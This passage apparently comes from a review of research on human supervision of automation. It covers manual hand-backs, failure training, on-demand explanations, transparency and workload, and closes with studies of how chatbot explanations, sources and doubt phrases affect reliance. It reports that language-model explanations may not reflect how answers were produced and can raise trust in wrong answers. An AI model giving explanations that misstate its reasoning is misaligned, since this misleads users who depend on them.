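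Eye tracking showed that pilots spent less time watching the automated fuel task when they had chosen to hand it off. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, and it does free attention for other work. But a pilot who looks less often could be slower to notice that the automation has stopped managing the fuel properly. A single unexpected failure at the end of the last session would have helped show whether the pilots' trust was justified.

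## Other ways to keep the operator mentally involved

When a system requires consent, the operator only has to say yes or no. Other designs have operators contribute more, in the hope that they will understand the situation better and cope better with a failure.

The idea rests on the generation effect, which is that people remember information better when they produce it themselves. In a typical experiment, people complete some word pairs, such as "hot–c___", and read others in full. Later, they remember more of the words they supplied. *The generation effect* (2007), a meta-analysis of 86 studies, found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score for words people supplied is higher than about 66 percent of the scores for words they only read. Another meta-analysis found a benefit of almost the same size when people learned from texts,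 and extra study time did not explain it.

The cause of the generation effect is less clear. In *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues used 310 experiments to assess seven theories. Without an agreed explanation, it is hard to predict how much an operator has to do to benefit. Air traffic also keeps changing, whereas word lists stay the same between study and test, so a controller who remembers devising a manoeuvre ten minutes ago still needs to know where the aircraft are now.

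Experiments on automation give the idea some support. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people did a control task with various levels of automation, which sometimes failed. While the automation worked, it helped most by carrying out the actions, but when it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. But more involvement did not always help. Performance was significantly worse when people and software worked out the options together than when either did so alone.

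Approving a proposal is rather like reading a completed word pair, because the automation has already supplied the answer. Designers can keep operators more involved by temporarily returning the task to them, exposing them to failures in training, or letting them request explanations. For much the same reason, some designers of AI assistants make users give their own answer before seeing the assistant's.

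### Handing the task back for a few minutes

Adaptive automation changes its share of the work while the task is under way, in response to conditions such as high workload or poor performance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists complacency, lost awareness and fading manual skills among the problems that adaptive automation might reduce.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested briefly returning a task to the operator. Participants did three 30-minute sessions of the flight simulation described earlier, in which automation handles the engine gauges. Some participants took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. Others did so only if they had been monitoring the automation poorly. For a control group, the gauges stayed automated throughout.

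Participants caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that could receive a manual period caught significantly more after it. The benefit lasted for at least part of the remaining 40 or so minutes of automated work, but the experiment can't show whether it would last a full working day.

Handing the task back only to poor monitors spares other operators the extra work, but poor monitors would be hard to identify in a real control room. An operator's record of catching failures is weak evidence of how well they monitor if the automation has hardly ever failed, so managers would have to introduce failures deliberately or judge operators by where they look.

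The improvement may come from learning how often the gauges go wrong, rather than from the generation effect. While the gauges are automated, the software corrects most faults before anyone has to think about them, but a person who takes over has to deal with every fault. In Wickens's model of attention, learning how often faults occur would raise expectancy and lead the person to look more often. If so, a manual period without faults might do little good.

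Later results are less encouraging. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, gave half of 54 students repeated five-minute periods of manual control over four 25-minute sessions, and gave the other half none. Students caught more faults and responded faster while they had manual control, but the improvement did not last once the automation resumed. Another experiment, with a single manual period halfway through, also found no significant effect.

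Five minutes may be too short. Jones also divided the students among three levels of reliability, which left nine people in each condition, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Because the evidence is mixed, designers should not count on the 1996 result.

Manual periods may still affect where people look. In a 90-minute experiment, Avril, Cegarra and colleagues found that people with perfectly reliable automation looked at the automated task less and less. Planned manual periods made this decline much smaller, which should help people notice a failure.

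Chen, Visser, Huf and Loft (2017) varied automation for a different purpose in a simulated submarine control room, where people keep track of nearby vessels. Their software switched on and off according to how busy the task was. Compared with no automation, it neither improved performance nor reduced workload, and it lowered situation awareness. No form of automation in their experiments significantly harmed performance when people returned to manual control, so there was no impairment that switching could have reduced. Alternating between manual and automatic control therefore doesn't guarantee better awareness.

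The workload cost is clearer than the benefit. Operators do a fifth of the task themselves if they work manually for ten minutes for every 40 minutes of automation, or for five minutes in every 25. Jones found an effect on rated workload in the first session but not across all sessions. The changeover can also add work. In a series of experiments with 120 people, workload stayed higher for a time after a task passed between the person and the automation.

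### Exposing people to failures in training

Training lets people experience an automation failure where it can do no harm. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something went wrong, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking to open readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

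The experimenters told every student that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. These students kept a record of the faults they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback so they would know about the misses. The others trained with an aid that worked perfectly.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to notice the fault before it became critical, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced misses in training. This is one of the few experiments to test a first failure in actual use. The difference is large, but each group had about ten people.

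When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the gap had almost disappeared: 22 percent of the warned students and 18 percent of the others failed to notice. The warned students seem to have learned about as much from a single miss during the test as the others had learned from the training. Exposure in training may therefore work by letting operators experience their first failure in a safe setting.

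The benefit did not extend to wrong advice. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Researchers call following wrong advice a commission error, as distinct from an omission error, which is failing to notice a problem because the automation gave no alarm.

An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper used the same kind of task but exposed people to false diagnoses in training. Together, the two experiments show that the effect is narrow.

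| Failure experienced in training | Checking while the aid reports no fault | Checking the aid's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed faults | Increased | No change |
| False diagnoses | No clear change | Increased |

Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function the automation performs. That is sensible, but trainers can include only the failures they know about. If the effect of training is as narrow as these experiments suggest, it may not prepare people for other failures.

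More checking does not always prevent commission errors either. Students who caught the false diagnosis had opened, on average, 89 percent of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it (only three or four people) had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong, so their mistake could not have come from failing to check the readings.

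*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, is more pessimistic, concluding that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which includes both omission and commission errors. The first conclusion is compatible with the life-support experiments, because practising with an aid that works differs greatly from practising with one that fails. The second seems too strong for omission errors, given the fall from 80 to 18 percent, but it fits the results for commission errors well.

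Experiencing misses created more work. While the aid was reporting no fault, students who had experienced misses opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others. Bahner and colleagues did not report how demanding the students found this. The extra checking did not fade noticeably over the first nine faults, but the test took place on the same day as the training. After months without a failure, operators would probably be less alert to the possibility of one and check less, so they might need refresher training.

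### Letting operators call up explanations

An on-demand display requires less of operators than manual control. They choose to see an explanation but do not produce it, so the generation effect gives only weak grounds for expecting a benefit. The stronger argument is that people who ask for information think it is worth having, so they may read it more carefully than information that is always on the screen. Vogl and colleagues recommended on-demand explanations for Army pilots but did not test them in their experiment.

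Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020), in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, compared two ways of explaining an agent's suggestions for managing several vehicles. Some people could request information as they needed it, and others had to step through the whole explanation in a fixed order. The people who could request information trusted the system more and performed at least as well. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, this group asked for the fuller information on 68 percent of trials and decided faster, with similar accuracy.

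The time saved may come simply from not having to click through every step. Vered and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether choosing works better than having the whole explanation on the screen from the start.

Tatasciore and colleagues made that comparison with the vehicle task. In one block of 50 missions, students could choose between the simple display and the one with charts of the software's reasoning. On other missions, the experimenters chose the display for them.

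In the experiment with 73 students, participants looked at the map and weights for six seconds, rated the mission's difficulty, and then chose a display before seeing the software's advice. In the experiment with 88 students, the advice was visible from the start, and participants could click to add the charts at any time.

| | 73 students | 88 students |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
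| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |
| Students who sometimes chose it | 57 | 55 |

In the smaller experiment, missions on which students asked for the charts had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for other missions. In the larger one, 63 percent of the students who used the charts at least once said they decided when to use them based on difficulty, for instance using them when several factors affected the vehicles.

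The choice did not help students tell good advice from bad. In both experiments, they accepted slightly more correct advice when they had a choice than when they had only the simple display, but they did not reject significantly more wrong advice. They also did not do significantly better than when the charts were always there. Even after practice, in the last block of the larger experiment, students who could choose did not differ significantly from those with either fixed display, although permanent charts did improve sensitivity in that block.

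In the smaller experiment, students also rated their workload higher after the block in which they could choose a display, even though it had half as many missions as the block without a choice. Having to choose may have been tiring. In the larger experiment, students rated their workload after every mission, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the displays.

### Why people turn down information that could help

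Opening the charts took the students almost no effort. Tatasciore and colleagues had avoided clutter and delay because people in a pilot study were reluctant to ask for the fuller display. Yet students in the main experiments declined it on more than half of missions. Operators whose displays are slower or more crowded might ask for it even less often.

Tatasciore and colleagues think effort is the likely reason. Opening the charts takes a click, but using them requires comparing symbols and numbers with the map. People have to make that effort each time but benefit from it only occasionally.

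Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong, and the operator catches 140 of the errors without an explanation. If the operator requested an explanation for every recommendation, and the explanations exposed every error, the operator would catch 60 more. The other 940 requests would make no difference to the errors caught. If only ten recommendations were wrong and the operator caught seven unaided, 997 of the 1,000 requests would make no difference. An operator might reasonably stop asking for explanations, even if one of the three remaining errors could destroy an aircraft.

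The students asked for the charts on 40 percent of high-risk missions and 37 percent of low-risk ones, a difference that was not significant, even though higher stakes should make a request more worthwhile. The risk was only the loss of part of a bonus, but the same kind of risk had led Loft and colleagues' participants to check more. Perhaps the students did not believe the charts would improve their decisions. If so, the results for fixed displays suggest they were partly right, since the charts mostly help people accept good advice.

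People may also ask at the wrong times. The students requested the charts when a mission looked hard, but a mission can look easy because they have overlooked something. In the invented mission with the storm, a student who hasn't noticed the storm has no reason to open the chart that could expose the software's mistake. Students in the smaller experiment could not request the charts in response to suspicious advice, because they had to choose before seeing it. If requests have nothing to do with whether the advice is wrong, someone who asks on 40 percent of missions will have the charts for only 40 percent of the errors.

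It is still unclear whether the students asked for the charts too seldom. They tended to ask on harder missions, so comparing their accuracy with and without the charts would be misleading, and Tatasciore and colleagues draw no conclusion for this reason. Researchers could find out by granting a random half of the requests and comparing accuracy between the granted and refused ones. If accuracy hardly differed, the students would have lost little by not asking more often.

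Tatasciore and colleagues suggest showing people how difficult each mission is, perhaps based on how well they have done on similar missions without help. This could correct overconfidence, but like a confidence figure, it would not help if it were based on the same faulty data as the advice.

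## What transparency costs in workload and time

Students in the vehicle task may have declined the charts because reading them seemed to take more effort than it was worth. People use automation partly to save work, so a display that helps them catch failures is a poor remedy if reading it takes most of the effort that the automation saves.

### Why a display can add work or save it

Explaining automation to operators is likely to increase their workload and take more of their time, because they have to read the explanation, find the part that matters, and combine it with everything else on the screen.

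A display can also save the operator work. For example, a correct chart in the vehicle task shows the total travel time, so a student doesn't have to add the storm's delay and remember the result while comparing the other scores. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* gives the example of a robot that reports the cause of abnormal road conditions so that people don't have to guess.

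Whether the display saves or adds work depends on how people use it. A student who accepts the chart's totals avoids the arithmetic, but one who checks them has to do the arithmetic and read the chart as well. The display therefore saves the most work for people who don't check it, and they are the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

### How measures of workload disagree

Many of these experiments measure workload with NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. They then consider the six items in pairs and choose which of each pair contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and an item's weight is the number of times the person chose it:

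workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

A total workload score can change for reasons that have little to do with hard thinking. In a study by Guznov and colleagues, people supervising a robot on a track rated their workload higher when the robot was more transparent. According to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, the increase came mainly from physical demand, perhaps because participants counted the extra reading as physical effort.

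In Kaber's *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control*, 48 novices controlled a simulated uncrewed aircraft, and those with the most transparent display gave the lowest workload ratings. They reported less effort and frustration, but their ratings of mental demand did not differ significantly from the other groups'.

Performance on a second task shows how much attention a person has to spare. Wright (2016) found that people who saw RoboLeader's reasoning seemed to do better on their second task, with no increase in workload or response time. That is a good sign, but people could also have attention to spare because they skipped the explanation.

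Physiological measures of workload are also ambiguous. In one experiment with the squad robot, participants looked longer at the display when it contained more information. The review counts this as higher workload, but they may have been reading the new information, as the designers intended.

These measures can give different results for the same display. A 2020 review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft found a possible increase in workload in one study that measured pupil size, yet *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites the same review as evidence that transparency need not raise perceived workload. Both can be right, because people may work harder without feeling that they do. Vogl and colleagues' results for Army pilots also differed between the combined analysis and the pilots' own ratings.

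Fallon, Blaha and colleagues, in *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*, propose measuring the effects of transparency by processing efficiency. The standard capacity coefficient compares how fast someone handles two sources of information together with the speed expected if neither slowed the other down. A value of 1 means no interference, and a value below 1 means that the extra information slows the person down. Fallon and colleagues demonstrated the method with data from one person, so their results do not yet show how large the slowdown usually is.

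*Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026) describes research in which people performed best at moderate workload and made more errors when they had too little to do. So someone who has watched a reliable autopilot for hours might benefit from a display that takes some effort to follow.

### Why the reviews reach different verdicts

Four syntheses of this research seem to differ on how much transparency helps. Two are meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of separate experiments. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, reached the favourable conclusions described earlier. Rajabiyazdi was more cautious in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*.

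| Synthesis | What it covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara and colleagues | Five experiments based on models of transparency | Narrative review | Signs of more accurate use of automation, and a possible workload cost |
| *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* | 17 studies of safety-critical tasks | Systematic search, then a comparison of the direction of results | Performance often improved, and workload rose in only two studies |
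| Sargent and colleagues | Transparency, including confidence ratings and instruction | Meta-analysis | A large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed |
| Rajabiyazdi | Ten studies of task performance | Meta-analysis | Too uncertain to conclude that transparency improves performance on average |

The syntheses addressed different questions. Rajabiyazdi's ten-study comparison covered task performance, so it doesn't show whether workload rose. Sargent and colleagues' average includes training in how an algorithm works, so it may not apply to a display that explains each decision.

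Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis did not establish a benefit from transparency, but it did not rule one out either. It used ten studies to draw conclusions about comparable studies in general. In a hypothetical case, ten studies might give an average improvement of 0.3 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.4 either way. The true average could then be a substantial gain, no change or a slight loss.

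The review of 17 studies, by contrast, could not pool the results because some papers reported few statistics, so it mostly recorded whether each measure improved, worsened or showed no effect. The studies' samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and small studies can easily miss a modest increase in workload.

Workload ratings in Gegoff and colleagues' reliability experiment had a standard deviation of about 15 points. If ratings vary that much, researchers comparing two separate groups need about 140 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point increase. Experiments that give each person both displays usually need fewer people. Still, if several small studies find no significant increase, that is only modest evidence that transparency does not increase workload.

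The review also found that the results depended on the operator's job. None of the six studies where people responded to proposals found a change in workload. For response time, one study found slower responses, two found faster ones and one found no difference. When people supervised automation and sometimes intervened, workload more often fell. Only five of the 17 studies measured awareness, workload and performance together, so few could show whether better performance came with higher workload or lower awareness.

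### What separates the savings from the costs

Some of the clearest results come from experiments that differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Workload with the fuller display | What the fuller display added |
|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, reliability experiment | Lower (53.0 compared with 57.6 out of 100) | How the software calculated its scores |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Lower (4.2 compared with 4.5 out of 10) | Charts of the software's reasoning |
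| Kaber | Lower (37 compared with 44 out of 100) | Colour coding, alerts and measuring tools |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, component automation | Lower | Activity shown beside components, along with detailed displays and messages |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, plant-wide agent | No difference | Two separate displays of the agent's activity |
| van de Merwe and colleagues, navigators | No difference, but slower comprehension | The system's reasoning and input data |
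| Guznov and colleagues | Higher | More text about the robot |

Experience does not explain the pattern. Nuclear operators found the work easier with component displays, and so did students with charts. The navigators were also professionals, but their workload did not change. However, 12 of the 17 studies in the review used people without relevant expertise, so there are few professionals to compare with them.

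Transparency does not reliably raise workload, even when operators have several tasks. Kaber's participants had to find coordinates, estimate distances, monitor readings and deal with alarms, and the most transparent display still lowered their workload ratings. The advantage seemed larger when the aircraft flew faster and events came more quickly, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

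Where designers put the information may matter more, although the nuclear experiments that suggest this also differed in the kind of automation. The separate screens for the plant-wide agent did not raise the crews' workload ratings. Their drawback was that crews missed deviations, which workload ratings alone would not have shown.

The format of the information may also matter. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their detailed display saved time and effort, unlike earlier displays, because it used icons and graphs. Earlier designs relied more on text, as Guznov and colleagues' robot did.

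The comparison display may be the most important difference. Gegoff and colleagues' simple charts left people to work out how the software had reached its scores, and a full explanation can seem to demand little time or effort when compared with a display like that.

The design of Kaber's comparison favored the transparent display even more. People with the standard display had to compare each reading with its normal range, while the most transparent display flagged abnormal readings. People using the most transparent display noticed warnings in an average of 4.1 seconds, compared with 9.8 seconds for the standard display. The transparent display also had a distance-measuring tool, which reduced the average error from 12.9 to 0.8 percent.

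These improvements came partly from the display automating more of the work, so Kaber's result does not show that explaining automation saves effort. Operators who no longer estimated distances themselves might also be less likely to notice if the measuring tool gave a wrong distance.

### Deadlines and second tasks

An operator in an emergency may have no time to read an explanation. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* by giving people either 25 or 12 seconds for each mission in the vehicle task. The shorter limit made people use the advice less accurately and raised their workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy overall but did not protect people from the effects of the shorter limit.

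Twelve seconds leaves little time for careful checking. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, which had a 25-second limit, students with charts took an average of 10.7 seconds to make a correct decision, so many of their decisions must have taken longer.

A second task seems to change how people use a transparent display. In *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?*, Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) gave some people another task that the automation did not help with. People without the extra task used the advice more accurately when transparency was higher, while those with it decided faster, trusted the automation more and agreed with it more readily. The busier people may have taken the explanation as a reason to accept the advice instead of checking the explanation. If so, faster decisions and stable workload ratings would be a warning sign, because people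 would be saving time by checking less.

When transparency was higher, participants in Loft and colleagues' study checked advice less and decided faster, with no change in workload. Their average accuracy did not fall, but it can hold steady even when people miss a rare failure that checking would have caught.

High workload may also stop people from using explanations at all. In *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, Lehman (2019) studied when people hand a task over to automation during simulated military surveillance. Each participant used three levels of transparency, and the automation was more reliable for some participants than for others. Participants trusted the more reliable automation more, but transparency affected neither their trust nor how often or how quickly they handed over the task.

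Lehman suggests that the main task was so demanding that participants could use little beyond the automation's recommendation. That would seriously limit the usefulness of transparency, because people have the most reason to hand over work when they are busy. But participants were also reluctant to give up control, even when the automation was highly reliable and they were running out of time, so a better explanation might not have changed their minds even if they had had plenty of time to read it. Testing the same displays with an easier main task would help separate these possibilities.

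### Changing the display to suit the operator

If explanations help operators at some moments and hinder them at others, software could adjust how much it shows. Akash, McMahon and colleagues designed a system that does this by estimating the operator's trust and workload (*Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, 2020).

Their participants searched 15 buildings on each of three simulated missions and tried to finish as quickly as possible. Before each search, a robot reported whether it had detected gunmen and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy armour. Anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds to an injury. If p is the probability that gunmen are present, the expected times are:

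light armour = 3 + 20p seconds

heavy armour = 7 seconds

Light armour is therefore faster on average only when the chance of meeting gunmen is below 20 percent. Participants who trust the robot too much will take light armour into dangerous buildings, and those who trust it too little will waste time in heavy armour.

The least transparent display showed only the robot's report and recommendation. The next level added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors had detected, and the highest level gave still more detail. The extra information could help people judge the recommendation, but it took time to read.

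The software infers trust and workload from behaviour because it cannot observe them directly. It treats agreement with the robot as a sign of trust and a slow response as a sign of high workload. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for high and low workload, and a slow response is three times as likely when workload is high as when it is low. After one slow response, it would estimate a 75 percent chance of high workload. The full model also accounts for how trust and workload change over time, including after the robot makes a mistake.

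Akash and colleagues compared three rules for changing the display with a system that did not adapt, and concluded that adjusting transparency in this way can improve the combined performance of person and machine. One advantage over letting operators ask for explanations is that the software could show more to someone who trusts the robot too much and would never ask.

Response time is a weak measure of workload. An operator may respond slowly because the display is overwhelming, or because they have noticed a discrepancy and are investigating it. In the second case, software that removes information to reduce workload could interrupt the check that would have caught a failure. A quick response is also ambiguous, since the operator may understand the situation or may have stopped reading. Eye tracking could help distinguish these cases, but it would not show what the operator had understood.

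### How much of the saving is left

The 2024 vehicle experiment gives a rough estimate of the time advice saves. Students took about 14.2 seconds per decision when practicing without advice, 11.7 seconds with advice and 10.7 seconds with advice and charts. The charts seem to have increased the time saved from about 2.5 seconds to 3.5.

Students practiced first, however, and would probably have become faster even without the advice. Their workload ratings averaged 4.2 out of 10 during practice, 4.5 with advice, and 4.2 with advice and charts. There is no sign that the advice made the task feel easier, though students may have been more tired by the later missions.

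The time saved also doesn't measure how long careful reading takes, because students could accept advice without examining the charts. In Gegoff and colleagues' later experiment, where students also had to judge the charts' accuracy, those with detailed charts took about 1.5 seconds longer to make a correct decision than those with no charts. Students may have spent part of the extra time answering the added question, and the experiments differed in other ways. Even so, the comparison suggests that charts may save time only when people can skim them.

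An invented example shows how the extra time adds up. Suppose an operator takes 14 seconds to decide alone, 4 seconds to accept advice after a glance, and another 7 seconds to read the explanation carefully. The automation makes 1,000 recommendations, of which ten are wrong. The operator catches no errors by glancing, but catches 70 percent of those in the cases they read carefully.

| Strategy | Total time | Time saved compared with working alone | Wrong recommendations caught, out of ten |
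|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all advice after a glance | 67 minutes | 167 minutes | 0 |
| Read every explanation | 183 minutes | 50 minutes | 7 |
| Read 30 percent, chosen at random | 102 minutes | 132 minutes | About 2 |
| Read 30 percent, containing eight of the ten errors | 102 minutes | 132 minutes | About 6 |

Reading every explanation leaves only 30 percent of the saving. More generally:

share of saving left = 1 − share of explanations read × reading time ÷ time saved by accepting advice after a glance

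In this example, accepting advice after a glance saves the operator ten seconds. If the operator spent ten seconds reading an explanation every time, the automation would save no time, though it could still be worth having if it made better decisions than the operator would alone.

The last row shows how a confidence display or a fog warning could preserve most of the saving if it directs the operator to the right cases.

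The cost of catching each error depends heavily on how often the automation fails:

reading time per error caught = reading time per case ÷ (share of advice that is wrong × share of errors caught by reading)

If each explanation takes 10 seconds to read and one recommendation in 100 is wrong, an operator who reads every explanation spends about 17 minutes reading for each error caught. The time would be 40 seconds at the error rate in the 2024 vehicle experiment, one in four, and nearly 28 hours with one error in 10,000. Reading every explanation can therefore seem practical in an experiment with frequent errors but take far too long in a control room where errors are rare.

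Designers can reduce this time by making errors quicker to see. If checking took one second instead of seven, the operator with one error in 100 would spend less than two and a half minutes per error caught. A side view in which one aircraft's path visibly crosses another's comes closer to a one-second check than a chart whose numbers the operator has to compare with a map.

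## Explanations and confidence statements from AI assistants

People who ask a chatbot a question also have to decide whether to check the answer or just glance at it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to write by processing huge amounts of text. They usually give reasons with an answer, and sometimes links to sources or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Much as with transparent displays, the hope is that reasons and expressions of doubt will lead people to correct the assistant when it is wrong, without slowing them down when it is right.

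### How far the comparison goes

An AI assistant that answers questions is much like the Recommender in the vehicle task. Both offer an answer and leave the decision to the person, so the same measures apply.

The Recommender's charts displayed its actual calculation, but a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. A chart with no storm symbol meant the software had left out the storm, whereas a chatbot may have used a fact that its explanation leaves out. Users often miss this difference. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) observed 16 people using ChatGPT, and nine took its explanations as a more or less accurate account of how it had reached its answers.

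Students in the vehicle task also had a map with everything they needed to check the advice. But people often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, so the only evidence they see may be an explanation from the system they are trying to check.

### Explanations and sources

Before chatbots were common, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested AI explanations with about 100 people in each condition. In one task, people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People working alone were right 82 percent of the time, and the AI alone was right 84 percent of the time. People's accuracy was 89 percent when they saw the AI's verdict and confidence, and 88 percent when the experimenters also highlighted the phrases that supported the verdict. Explanations tended to help when the AI was right but made people less accurate when it was wrong, both on these reviews and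 on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered all eight, half of them correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

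| What came with the answer | People correct when Theta was right | People correct when Theta was wrong | Minutes when Theta was right | Minutes when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73% | 32% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

Explanations made people agree with the AI assistant Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources improved people's accuracy in both cases, but people took about 11 seconds longer when Theta was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. They still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

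The best combination depends on how often the assistant is right. If people behaved the same way at every level of reliability, they would answer the most questions correctly with sources alone when the assistant was right less than 57 percent of the time. Above that, sources with an explanation would do better. With an assistant that was right 90 percent of the time, people would get 74 percent of questions right with sources and an explanation, and 69 percent with sources alone. A designer who wanted the highest overall accuracy would therefore add the explanation, even though people would catch fewer of the assistant's errors.

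Sources can help directly only if people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. On questions that Theta got wrong, people were right 37 percent of the time when they opened a source and 24 percent when they had sources but opened none. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Overall, people who clicked spent about twice as long on a question.

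People also rarely check sources when they use real chatbots. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that people clicked on or hovered over references less than 25 percent of the time on every system tested, yet most were satisfied with the answers. Kim and colleagues used real, mostly accurate links, so their sources were more useful than those people often get in practice. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which links increased trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented.

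### When written reasons help people catch errors

The most encouraging result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested people on LSAT questions and on visual puzzles that involve choosing the shape that completes a pattern.

In a preliminary experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after also seeing an explanation. They were right 37 percent of the time alone, 50 percent with the AI's answer, and 49 percent with the explanation added. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not make them more accurate.

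The main experiments compared groups of 20 people and used an AI that was right on 60 percent of the problems. To correct a wrong answer, people had to find the right one, which is harder than rejecting the AI's answer.

| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | A language model's explanation | 84% | 16% | 57% |
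| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| LSAT | Nothing else | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| LSAT | An expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55% | 35% | 47% |
| LSAT | A language model's explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |

On the LSAT questions, the model's explanations helped people accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones. Only people who saw these explanations did better than the AI alone. On the puzzles, the differences between kinds of support were not statistically significant.

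One possible reason is that people can compare an explanation of an LSAT question directly with the written argument, whereas with a visual puzzle they have to match a description in words to the picture. The LSAT result needs repeating because the groups were small, and because Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for corrected errors, which suggests a copying mistake.

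Palod and colleagues studied people who could not easily check a language model's answers. High school graduates judged the model's answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the long text that some models generate before answering. Other groups saw a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. We calculated the last three columns of the table from the published rates.

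| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 47% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 45% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 48% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The sensitivity scores do not support this, because people did about as well with the reasoning trace. The two differed mainly in response bias, since the trace made people much more inclined to agree and the arguments for and against did not.

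The increase in errors caught is also uncertain. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged four wrong answers, so the rise from 47 to 53 percent is only about six more errors caught, which could easily be due to chance.

Another experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), found that explanations led people to rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the predictions already followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. The explanations also greatly changed how long people took to decide.

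### Expressions of doubt

People rely much more on answers that sound confident. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 percent of the time and on answers that began "I'm completely sure it's" 92 percent of the time.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested whether expressions of uncertainty from an AI help people catch its errors. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Most also had an AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. For some people, half of its answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in an impersonal form ("It's unclear, but it seems…").

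| Help from the AI | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 65% | 1.57 |
| Answers with no doubt | 89% | 33% | 2.13 |
| Half the answers with impersonal doubt | 89% | 40% | 2.03 |
| Half the answers with first-person doubt | 90% | 48% | 2.10 |

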